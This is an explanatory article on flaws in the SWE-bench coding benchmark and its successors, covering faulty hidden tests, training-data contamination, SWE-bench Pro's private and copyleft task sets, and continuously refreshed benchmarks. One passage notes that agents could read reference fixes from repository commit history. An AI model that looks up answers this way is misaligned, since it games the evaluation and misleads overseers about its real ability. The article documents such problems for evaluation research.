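# Coding-agent benchmarks built to avoid the flaws of SWE-bench

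## How SWE-bench works and what audits found wrong with it

SWE-bench is an automatically scored benchmark that tests whether an AI system can fix real software. Each problem comes from the history of an open-source Python project, where a user reported a bug or requested a feature and the project accepted a developer's code change in response. The system gets the report or request and the code as it stood before that change, and has to write its own working change. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) released 2,294 such problems from 12 projects. Claude 2, the best model tested, solved 1.96% of them.

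The systems now tested on SWE-bench are coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop to complete a task. A program called the scaffold gives the model its tools, prompts and limits. Scores rose quickly. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the top model on the official leaderboard solved 76.8% of the benchmark's most used subset. By then, audits had shown that this score doesn't measure skill alone, because some tests reject correct solutions, others accept wrong ones, and models had seen some of the answers in training. Successor benchmarks try to remove these flaws with methods that range from collecting new issues to writing every task from scratch. Most of the flaws result from how SWE-bench creates and grades its tasks.

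### From issue to verdict

Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests, the proposed code changes that developers submit to a project on the hosting site GitHub. They kept the ones that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that also edited the project's test files. They then split each pull request in two. The edits to test files became the hidden tests, which the agent never sees and which decide whether its change passes. Everything else became the reference patch, the developers' own fix, which serves as the known correct answer. (Many papers call it the gold patch.)

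Next, the SWE-bench team ran each candidate task's tests twice, once without the reference patch and once with it. Fail-to-pass tests fail the first time and pass the second, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that nothing else has broken. The team removed candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests or would not install, which left 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of these tests come from test files that the original pull request edited, so the rest of the project's test suite doesn't affect whether a solution passes.

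The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole repository at the commit just before the fix. The issue averages 195 words, and the repository about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. When the agent has finished, a grading program resets the repository to the same commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's change, runs the tests and reads the log. The task is resolved only if the log shows that every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passed, so a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The SWE-bench leaderboard reports each agent's resolve rate, which is the share of tasks it resolves.

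Jimenez and colleagues describe one task from Sphinx, a documentation generator for Python code. The issue reports that a Sphinx extension called napoleon formats the "Other Parameters" section incorrectly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` is on. It includes the suspect lines of code and an example that reproduces the error. In the reference patch, the responsible function first checks the setting and then copies what the neighbouring function does for ordinary parameters. SWE-Llama, a model the SWE-bench team had trained for this kind of work, edited the right function but wrote it as though the setting were always on. One of the hidden tests builds documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the expected text. The output from SWE-Llama's version doesn't match, so the test fails and the task counts as unresolved.

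That verdict is fair, because the model's plausible fix would have broken the program for other users, and a test caught it. But Sphinx's developers wrote that test to check their own patch. They had no reason to ask whether it would accept every other correct patch or reject every wrong one, and the same is true of nearly every test in the set.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track the autonomy of its models but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, in which a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they are missing something. To pass the hidden test, the function must raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on in the pull request discussion. The agent cannot see that discussion,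 so it would have to guess both that the fix is a warning and how the warning is worded.

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently reviewed each task. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how underspecified the description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500. This set is called SWE-bench Verified. For two years, nearly every score that labs reported as "SWE-bench" came from it.

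GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set with the best open-source scaffold, and 33.2% of Verified. Part of that increase could come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed broken tasks rather than hard ones.

Reviewers in the screening had to rate whether the tests rejected good solutions, but they could report tests that accepted bad ones only in a free-text box for other major problems, a gap that mattered later. Some tasks also fail to run reliably on every machine. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that 16 of the 500 tasks do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so older scores are based on different numbers of tasks.

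### The documented flaws

Auditors have described eight flaws in SWE-bench and, in varying degree, in Verified.

1. Overly strict tests demand implementation details that the task never states, like the wording of that scikit-learn warning, and correct solutions fail them. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
2. Underspecified tasks leave out behaviour that the hidden tests check. An agent can do everything the description asks and still fail. OpenAI first called such tests wide.
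3. Low-coverage tests check only part of the requested change, so incomplete solutions pass.
4. Some issue texts give the solution away. Users who report a bug often paste in the fix they have in mind, and an agent can copy it. A sympy issue, for instance, contained the exact code of the later patch.
5. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. All 12 projects are public and popular, and their code, issues and release notes are just what model developers collect.
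6. The tasks come from a few projects in one language. Of the 2,294 original tasks, 850 (37%) are from Django, a framework for building websites. The screening made this worse: Willison lists 231 Django tasks among the 500 in Verified, or 46%, and a single one from the web framework Flask.
7. The edits are small. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, put the number of Verified tasks that change only one or two lines at 161 of 500. The median fix changes seven lines outside the test files, as *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports, and by the classification in *One to More, More to One* (2026) 86.2% of the fixes stay within one file and 87.0% of the tasks are bug fixes. OpenAI's reviewers thought a developer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the tasks, and more than an hour for only 45.
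8. The reference fix may be reachable in the test environment, since the copies of the repositories keep their full commit history; the developers of one model, in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), altered a successor benchmark's test image to stop agents reading the answer there.

Some of these flaws lower scores and others raise them. Overly strict tests and underspecified tasks cause false negatives (correct solutions graded as failed), so scores understate agents' ability. Low-coverage tests inflate scores by causing false positives (wrong solutions graded as passed). Contamination, given-away solutions and reachable fixes also inflate scores, because the agent may submit a correct patch that it did not work out itself. The narrow choice of projects and the small edits do not consistently raise or lower scores, but they limit how far even a perfectly graded score generalizes to other software.

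### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by the start of 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

The auditors ran o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks it did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, twice as many as had screened it in 2024. Whenever one of them reported a problem, another team checked the finding. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely hard or impossible even for the best model or human. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked behaviour missing from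 the description in 18.8%, while another 5.1% had other problems.

The example of an overly strict test is a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue was a request to make pyreverse take account of Python's type hints, the optional notes in code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developers did this by adding a helper function named `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the import fails and the agent fails the task before any test runs.

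Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this problem when they built SWE-bench. They discarded tasks whose tests hit import or attribute errors before the fix, because nobody can guess an arbitrary name. The pylint task still got past that filter and then past three human reviewers.

OpenAI's example of an underspecified task comes from sympy, an algebra library. One pull request fixed three faults in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description includes only the report about a missing root at zero, but the hidden tests cover all three faults. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

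The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 audited tasks, which o3 had trouble solving, not of all 500 tasks in Verified. Tasks with impossible tests are more likely to fall in that group. The reviewers found 49 tasks with overly strict tests, 26 with undescribed behaviour and 7 with other faults. These 82 tasks mean that at least 16.4% of Verified is faulty. The true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Even a task that o3 solved every time can have an overly strict test, if o3 happened to make the choice the test requires or had memorized it.

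If all 82 tasks were impossible, an agent with no inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was less than three points below that, which left little room to measure further improvement.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 tasks, not only the hard ones. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue text and the hidden tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as faulty only if both models flagged it, which was the case for 117 tasks (23%). These include tasks with overly strict tests and tasks with tests of behaviour that the issue does not mention, so the closest figure from the OpenAI audit is the 75 tasks with either fault.

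The two language models flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had classed as faulty, and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks known to be fine. If those rates held across the whole benchmark, the misses and false alarms would roughly cancel, and the true share of faulty tasks would be near the 23% that the models flagged. But the known cases are probably clearer than average. Human reviewers had unanimously approved the sound ones, and at least 90% of the top agents solved them. On borderline tasks, the models could err in either direction. Still, the 23% estimate fits well with the 16% floor, given that the estimate comes from models reading every task and the floor from engineers closely reading a few hard ones.

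### Answers the models already knew

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged nearly impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not specify. The model added the parameter, and its written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced one with that name around version 4.1.

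The auditors then built an automated test in which GPT-5 questioned three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit task details from the other model, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed beyond what the question had supplied, from none to strong. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and people read the transcripts that OpenAI later published.

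All three models reproduced parts of the answers. GPT-5.2 was shown a snippet of a Django issue about a needless database query and produced the condition that the reference patch adds, in the correct file and method. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for a task from astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the developers' comment above the changed lines word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task identifier, returned details of the task description and the full patch, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.

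This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks were affected. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for a different group of models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and noted when the model produced specifics it had not yet been told. Every model did this on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The second figure is stronger evidence that the models had seen the tasks, because a model that names the right file after two sentences about a Django bug may be relying on general knowledge of Django.

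The same team then disguised the repositories to measure how much agents benefit from familiarity with them. They renamed identifiers (Django's `QuerySet` class might become `LedgerSuite`), reworded issues, reordered functions and rewrote the code around the bug, all without changing its behaviour. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks that date from after the models' release, the same disguise left scores unchanged, although the agents needed more steps, so the disguise alone does not explain the drop. Chen and colleagues cannot fully separate the loss of memorised answers from the loss of general knowledge about famous projects, which would also hinder a human Django expert if everything in Django were renamed.

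In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found little difference in most models' performance between tasks from before and after the start of that year. This earlier result is only weakly reassuring, because those models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

Bad tests also give contaminated models a larger advantage. A model that has read the patch can supply the name `get_annotation`, which a model that hasn't seen it cannot guess. The more tasks like this a benchmark contains, the more its top scores depend on having seen the answers. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected real gains in ability. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but has since withdrawn that recommendation.

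### Tests that accept wrong solutions

The OpenAI audit covered tasks that agents failed, so it could not find wrong patches that passed the tests. Other groups examined the patches that passed.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually compared the reference patches with the 251 patches from SWE-agent, an early scaffold running GPT-4, that had passed all tests on the original benchmark. In 82 cases (32.67%), the solution was spelled out in the issue or in the comments below it. Another 78 patches (31.08%) were wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the developers' fix, and had passed because the tests were weak. Excluding both groups cut the agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

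That drop somewhat overstates the problem. SWE-bench stores comments separately from the issue text, and its creators did not show them to models in their own experiments, so the agent may not have seen solutions that appeared in comments. The leaderboard counted 286 tasks as solved, but the logs for 35 of them did not show that every test had passed. Removing those 35 alone lowers the rate to about 10.9%. On Verified, 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (about 22%) were wrong or incomplete.

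Comparing patches by hand does not scale. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o to decide where in a project new tests belonged and to write them. The researchers ran the new tests on each agent's patch and the reference patch, and two of them examined every case in which the results differed. In one such case, from the plotting library seaborn, the issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of its two inputs. The original test had gaps in both inputs at once, so an agent's patch passed even though it raised an error when only one input had a gap.

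Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests this way. They also found that when a log entry ran over two lines, the grader's log parser could mistake a stray remark such as "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks. With both problems fixed, 345 patches that had counted as passes turned out to be wrong, 169 of them on Verified and the rest on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of 300 tasks. Another study from that period, by Wang and colleagues, found that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on Verified were wrong, according to the summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

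The largest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as UTBoost. Its method has two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch. A program traces which lines in the same function or class influence the patched lines or depend on them. If the tests never execute one of these lines, GPT-5 writes a test that does.

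In the second stage, the model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is wrong. On a sample of 100, the verdicts on whether a mutant was wrong agreed with human verdicts 98% of the time. For every wrong mutant that passes the tests, the model writes a new test to catch it. If a harmless mutant fails, the model loosens the test responsible. The first batch of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Tests for unexecuted lines raised this only to 198, and the mutant stage raised it to 251.

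The team then regraded 11,041 patches from the top 30 leaderboard submissions, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests. In half of the 500 tasks, at least one patch failed. ByteDance's TRAE dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The 30 systems lost an average of 14.56 points.

Some of these rejections are clearly correct. According to the issue in one Django task, the "Save as new" button in the administration pages should depend on the permission to add objects, since that is what the button does. One agent made it depend on both the permission to add and the permission to change. The patch passed because the original tests didn't include a user with only the add permission, but such a user would not see the button. Other rejections are less clear. The team's lead example is a patch that passes a database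 password to another program without first converting it to text, and so fails when the password is a number. In the team's summary of the issue, the only change requested is to how the password is passed. A test with a numeric password arguably checks something missing from the description, which is the same flaw found in underspecified tasks.

Yu and colleagues checked for this problem by inspecting the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, they found tests that had copied quirks of the reference patch. One, for the testing tool pytest, required a printed value to be at most 42 characters long only because the developers had picked that limit. They corrected or removed such tests before computing the results above. They also report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) rightly objects that this figure measures the share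 of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of valid patches that the final tests reject. The team did examine 100 rejected patches, but they sorted them by type of error (47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete) and had no category for correct patches wrongly rejected. A more cautious count from the same data leaves out the 53 tasks altogether, in which case the new tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

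Some errors in the tests lower scores by about as much as others raise them, so taking 15 or 20% off every published score would be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu also regraded the top 30 submissions after having Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests they had flagged as too strict. Of the 2,186 failed patches they reran, 61% passed, which would give each submission 33 to 60 more tasks, or 6.6 to 12 points. This is probably an overestimate, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model had to loosen tests that had nothing wrong with them. SWE-ABS makes the opposite correction and takes away the equivalent of 73 tasks from the average system, while loosening the tests adds at most 60. Because the losses range from 10.6 to 18.4 points across systems and the gains from 6.6 to 12, a gap of a point or two on Verified doesn't show which of two agents is better.

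## Copyleft, held-out and commercial repositories in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up on Verified. Deng and Da built the benchmark with colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. To prevent contamination, they looked for code that developers of commercial models would avoid for legal reasons or could not get. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and fall into three sets.

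| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source of the code | Who can see the tasks | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public projects under copyleft licences | Anyone | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other public projects under copyleft licences | Scale AI | None |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private codebases bought from startups | Scale AI | Yes |

Human experts rewrote the task descriptions and reviewed the tests in all three sets. Deng and Da also capped each repository at 100 tasks, so that a model gains little from knowing one project well. This limits any project to 14% of the public set, compared with Django's 46% share of Verified. Deng and Da say that each repository usually contributes 50 to 100 tasks, but the commercial set averages only about 15, with 276 tasks from 18 codebases.

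### Whether copyleft keeps code out of training data

A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change a program, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release its source code under the same terms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache don't require this. Deng and Da argue that training data is likely to include popular permissively licensed code, and that companies have legal reasons to leave GPL code out. If a court treated a model's output as a modified version of GPL code, for instance, the company's customers might have to publish their own source code.

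In the post that launched SWE-bench Pro, Deng and Da's team at Scale AI called copyleft code "highly likely to be excluded from training data". On the leaderboard page, the team makes the weaker claim that the licence is a "legal deterrent".

A copyleft licence can deter developers from training on a public repository, but it doesn't stop a crawler from downloading the code. The deterrent works only if a model developer filters its training data by licence and the filter catches every copy. It would lose most of its force if courts decided that training on code is fair use. Models can also learn about the code from what people write about it, which the licence does little to prevent. GPT-5.2 associated Django's `edit_only` parameter with the right release, and a forum answer or blog post about a GPL project can contain the same kind of detail.

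*AgentSeal*, a July 2026 audit, measures how far the answers to the public set have spread. A program searched public code for text from all 731 tasks and, for 234 of them (32%), found text from the reference patch outside the original repository. These copies can be in forks, mirrors, course projects, evaluation datasets and other software that bundles the project's code. A licence filter could miss any copy that has lost its licence file.

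The auditors did not know when these copies appeared. Some may be newer than the models tested on the benchmark, and some may exist only because people copied the benchmark itself. The audit involved no models, so it measures the opportunity for contamination, not memorisation. A stricter comparison, against an index that stands in for training collections, matched only 12 tasks. The audit also counts 76 source repositories as probable members of the Stack v2, a large collection of public code, but that figure cannot be right as stated because the public set has only 11 repositories.

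Anyone who collects code widely can therefore get the fixes. Whether a model has seen them depends on how its developer filtered the training data. The licence can influence that filtering, but it doesn't guarantee that the fixes were left out.

### The held-out set

Deng and Da held back 858 tasks to check for overfitting later. They chose these tasks to mirror the public set but took them from 12 other copyleft projects. If a developer trains a model on the public tasks, or tunes a scaffold to them, the public score should rise more than the held-out score. In principle, the held-out set is a better comparison than the commercial set because it contains the same kind of open-source project as the public set.

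The check needs both scores, and outsiders have only had one. According to Deng and Da's leaderboard page, held-out results "will not be published on the public leaderboards", and the paper reports none. In October 2026, the overview page of Scale AI's leaderboard site, Scale Labs, still had no held-out ranking. Scale AI reserves the held-out set for internal evaluations and may have made the comparison privately, but outsiders still have no evidence about overfitting from this set, which makes up 46% of the benchmark.

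Published scores on the held-out set could reveal whether a model had trained on the benchmark's published tasks, but they would be much less useful for detecting training on the projects' own history. The held-out tasks are secret, but the projects behind them are public, along with the developers' fixes. A model trained on all of GitHub would have seen the answers to both sets and might do equally well on each.

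### Private code and who gets to see it

Of the three sets, the commercial set gives the strongest protection against contamination from ordinary web crawling, because its code was never on the public internet. Scale AI bought the repositories from startups and cannot release them for legal reasons.

The drawback of keeping the commercial set private is that outsiders cannot check its tasks. Engineers found the overly strict tests and underspecified tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. When OpenAI later examined the public set of SWE-bench Pro, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The share in the commercial set could be higher or lower. This uncertainty makes its scores harder to interpret, because a task with an impossible test lowers the resolve rate just as a hard task does.

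Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also exposes the code, because the scaffold has to send the model the task description and the contents of every file the agent opens. Deng and Da studied the agents' failures only on the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial one. They also ran open-weight models on their own machines, but could not do this with GPT-5 or Claude.

To address this problem, Scale Labs allows a model on a leaderboard only the first time its maker encounters the prompts. The commercial leaderboard does not seem to follow this rule strictly. In September 2026, the software company Morph made a copy of Deng and Da's commercial leaderboard that lists 14 models, including five from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Earlier OpenAI models had worked on the tasks before GPT-5.4 attempted them. There is no evidence that any developer kept this code or trained on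 it, but the set's secrecy now depends on both Scale AI and what several AI companies do with the data their servers receive.

### The drop from public to commercial scores

Deng and Da published the first scores in September 2025. All agents used the SWE-agent scaffold, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. Every model did worse on the commercial set.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points |
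|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

In the launch post, Deng and Da's team treated the drop as evidence that models are less able to solve new problems in private code. The paper instead attributes it to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases. The two sets of scores cannot separate these explanations, or show how much memorisation inflates the public scores, because the sets contain different projects.

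Scores on the public set vary widely by project. On some repositories every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. Agents also tended to do better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. If the startups' code resembles the harder public projects, scores could fall by ten points even if no model had memorised anything.

With only 276 commercial tasks, chance could also easily make a model that is equally able on both sets score five points higher or lower on one than on the other. Claude Opus 4.1's drop of 4.9 points is within that range, but GPT-5's drop at high effort is about twice as large. The real range is wider, because models tend to solve or fail tasks from the same codebase together.

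Limits on turns and cost affected scores more than the switch from public to commercial code. Scale AI acknowledged in October 2025 that the caps of 50 turns and $2 held the models back, and reran the public set with 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 25.9% to 41.8% on the same tasks with the same scaffold. That gain of 15.9 points is about 1.5 times its drop on the commercial set. Claude Sonnet 4 gained more, rising from 17.6% to 42.7%, and overtook GPT-5. In the capped runs, 63% of the wrong patches Sonnet 4 submitted were in a catch-all category that often means the agent reached a time or cost limit.

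GPT-5's uncapped score also varied between runs. An early results page from Deng and Da's team, also with 250 turns and no cost limit, lists it at 36.3%, with a warning that the results could change. The limits account for most of the rise, but two runs with the same stated limits differed by more than five points, so something else in the set-up also matters.

On the current leaderboards, a model's public and commercial scores can come from runs with different limits, which makes the gap between them misleading. In Morph's copy, GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, an apparent drop of 27 points. But the public score comes from the uncapped run, while the commercial score matches the capped 2025 run at medium effort. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same mismatch produces a gap of almost 34 points, four times the gap under equal limits.

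Four newer models allow a fairer comparison because they used the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both sets. According to the copy of Deng and Da's leaderboards, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell from 61.5% to 51.5%, the earlier Muse Spark from 55.0% to 44.7%, GPT-5.4 from 59.1% to 43.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 51.9% to 47.1%. Harder code alone should lower all four scores by roughly similar amounts, but GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points and Opus 4.6 lost 4.8. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from memorization on the public tasks, or it may be weaker in the languages or frameworks that the startups use. The difference between the two drops, 10.9 points, is also barely larger than its margin of error of about 10.

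### SWE-bench-secret

An earlier private benchmark had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. For *SWE-bench-secret*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Kio (2024) collected 457 tasks in the SWE-bench format from three popular public projects, which the thesis does not name. Researchers never receive the tasks. They submit their agent, which runs in a container on the benchmark's server, and get back a score and logs from which a program has removed the project names.

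This arrangement hides the tasks from the people who build agents, as Scale AI's leaderboards do for the commercial set. It does not hide the code from models, because the three projects are on GitHub. Kio acknowledges that researchers may still identify them. The two agents in the experiment used GPT-4o, connecting to Microsoft's Azure cloud in at least one configuration, so task text left the server during the test.

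To limit time and cost, Kio ran only 58 of the 457 tasks. SWE-agent solved one (1.72%) and AutoCodeRover solved two (3.45%). The two agents had scored 18.33% and 19.00% on public tasks. Kio suggests that exposure to the public tasks during training may have contributed to the difference.

The dates of the solved tasks, however, suggest that the agents did not rely on memorised fixes. Half of the 58 tasks were from 2024, which Kio chose because it lay beyond the training data of most models, and half were from 2022 and 2023. Both agents solved only tasks from 2024, although memorisation should have helped them more with the older ones. Kio notes the paradox and suggests that older code may contain outdated syntax or less standard practices.

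With so few successes, the pattern could easily be chance. It could also come from the choice of projects. One project supplied 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 and all the solved tasks, and Kio deliberately left it out of the older half. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the agents benefited from the year or from the project, and the overall scores may be low only because the other two projects were harder.

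### What models remember and what they recognise

Questioning models directly about the tasks can reveal contamination without comparing different projects. OpenAI ran its automated questioning on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination in Pro, but the cases were much rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

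This is the best evidence in favour of Deng and Da's choice of code, but it does not show that the licences made the difference. Verified draws heavily on Django, which people have discussed and copied for two decades, and models would remember less famous projects less well under any licence. The patches in SWE-bench Pro are also much longer, averaging 107 changed lines across four files, and Deng and Da excluded trivial edits. Reciting one in full is therefore far harder than reciting a typical seven-line fix from Verified. OpenAI also gave no count for SWE-bench Pro, so it is unclear how much "rarer" the problem is there.

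The result is also dated. OpenAI reported it in February 2026, when SWE-bench Pro had been public for only five months. Models trained since then have had more opportunity to encounter the tasks and discussions of them.

A model can also benefit from knowing a project even if it doesn't remember any of the fixes. This familiarity probably explains part of the drop that Chen and colleagues found when they disguised the repositories in Verified. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost the most, 14.4 points, but they ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The three models that attempted all 500 tasks lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points.

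The new names had the largest effect of the four layers of the disguise. A program makes a dictionary of substitutes for the project's own classes, functions and file paths, but not for Python's built-in names or outside libraries. It then translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates the agent's commands back, so the original code still runs.

Chen and colleagues ran the tests before the agent started to make sure that the reordered and rewritten versions still posed the same problem. They kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. People also checked 100 random examples from each layer. Every task had three disguised versions, and the reported scores are averages over them.

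| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without disguise | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | No change | No change | −2.0 points |
| New names | −7.4 points | −6.4 points | −6.0 points |
| Reordered definitions | −1.6 points | −3.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Rewritten code | −1.2 points | −2.2 points | −2.8 points |
| All four together | −8.4 points | −11.2 points | −6.0 points |

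Agents depended on being able to guess where things were in the repository, but not on the issue's exact wording, since rewording it made almost no difference. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, more than 80% of the extra actions under the full disguise went into navigating, searching, reading and trying out code, and less than 20% into editing and testing. DeepSeek's average number of actions rose from 46 to 100, and it lost the fewest points of the three.

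GPT-5.4-mini showed a similar loss on a task with no fix to recall. The team asked it 144 questions about how three other projects work, and its average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 when those projects were disguised. DeepSeek's score fell by only about half a point. Familiar names seem to help some models understand a repository in general, beyond any help in recalling a particular patch.

The evidence that the disguise does not simply make tasks harder is weaker than the evidence for the main result. It comes from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On Verified, it solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise, but the same proportional drop here would have been only four or five tasks.

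The team did not test the disguise on SWE-bench Pro. Doing so would separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty far better than the commercial set can, because the agent would face the same public tasks with and without the names it knows. The results on Verified suggest one reason private code produces lower scores. In a Django task about a method that the framework wrongly overwrites, an agent needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. The 50-turn limit in Deng and Da's 2025 runs would probably have ended the second attempt long before the agent had a patch. Startup code is similarly unfamiliar to agents, so some failures on the commercial set may have come from agents that ran out of turns while still looking for the right file.

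## Benchmarks that keep adding new issues

SWE-bench Pro relies on licences and secrecy to keep its tasks out of training data. Another approach is to use only tasks newer than a model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training data. The model cannot have memorised the fix for a bug reported after that date, because the fix did not exist yet. This works for public code under any licence, and outsiders can inspect every task.

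Using issues newer than the model keeps it from having seen the fix, but it may still know the project. Chen and colleagues found that familiar names alone raised scores on Verified by 6 to 7 points. The protection is also temporary, because the next model's training data can include both the issue and its fix. A benchmark therefore needs new tasks about as often as labs release models, and preparing them by hand is too slow. Most of the work is getting each project to install and run its tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that this took more than 200 hours for SWE-Gym, an earlier set of 2,438 tasks. Two benchmarks from spring 2025, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, use language models to do this work.

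### How SWE-bench-Live builds its tasks

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft searched GitHub in April 2025 for Python projects that more than 1,000 users had starred, or bookmarked, and found 8,577. Of these, 3,316 had more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks (copies made by other developers) and at least 60% Python code. Of those, 2,609 had a valid open-source licence.

The team then matched issues with the pull requests that resolved them, using SWE-bench's collection script with added rules that depend less on exact wording. As in SWE-bench, each pull request had to change the project's tests. The first release includes only issues from January 2024 onwards.

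Each task also needs a Docker image, a package that contains the project and all the software it needs to run. An agent called RepoLaunch builds one for every task:

1. It picks out the files that are likely to contain set-up instructions, such as the README.
2. It works out from them which version of Python the project needs, starts a container with that version and opens a command line inside it.
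3. It installs the project by trial and error, reading the output of each command before choosing the next. It can search the web or the project's issue tracker for help.
4. A second agent works out the test command and runs it. If tests fail, the first agent gets the results and tries again.
5. Once the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container as an image.

Old code often fails to install because many projects don't specify which versions of other packages they need. Python's installer, pip, then fetches the newest versions, which may no longer work with the code. RepoLaunch points pip to a substitute server that offers only versions released before the date of the task's code.

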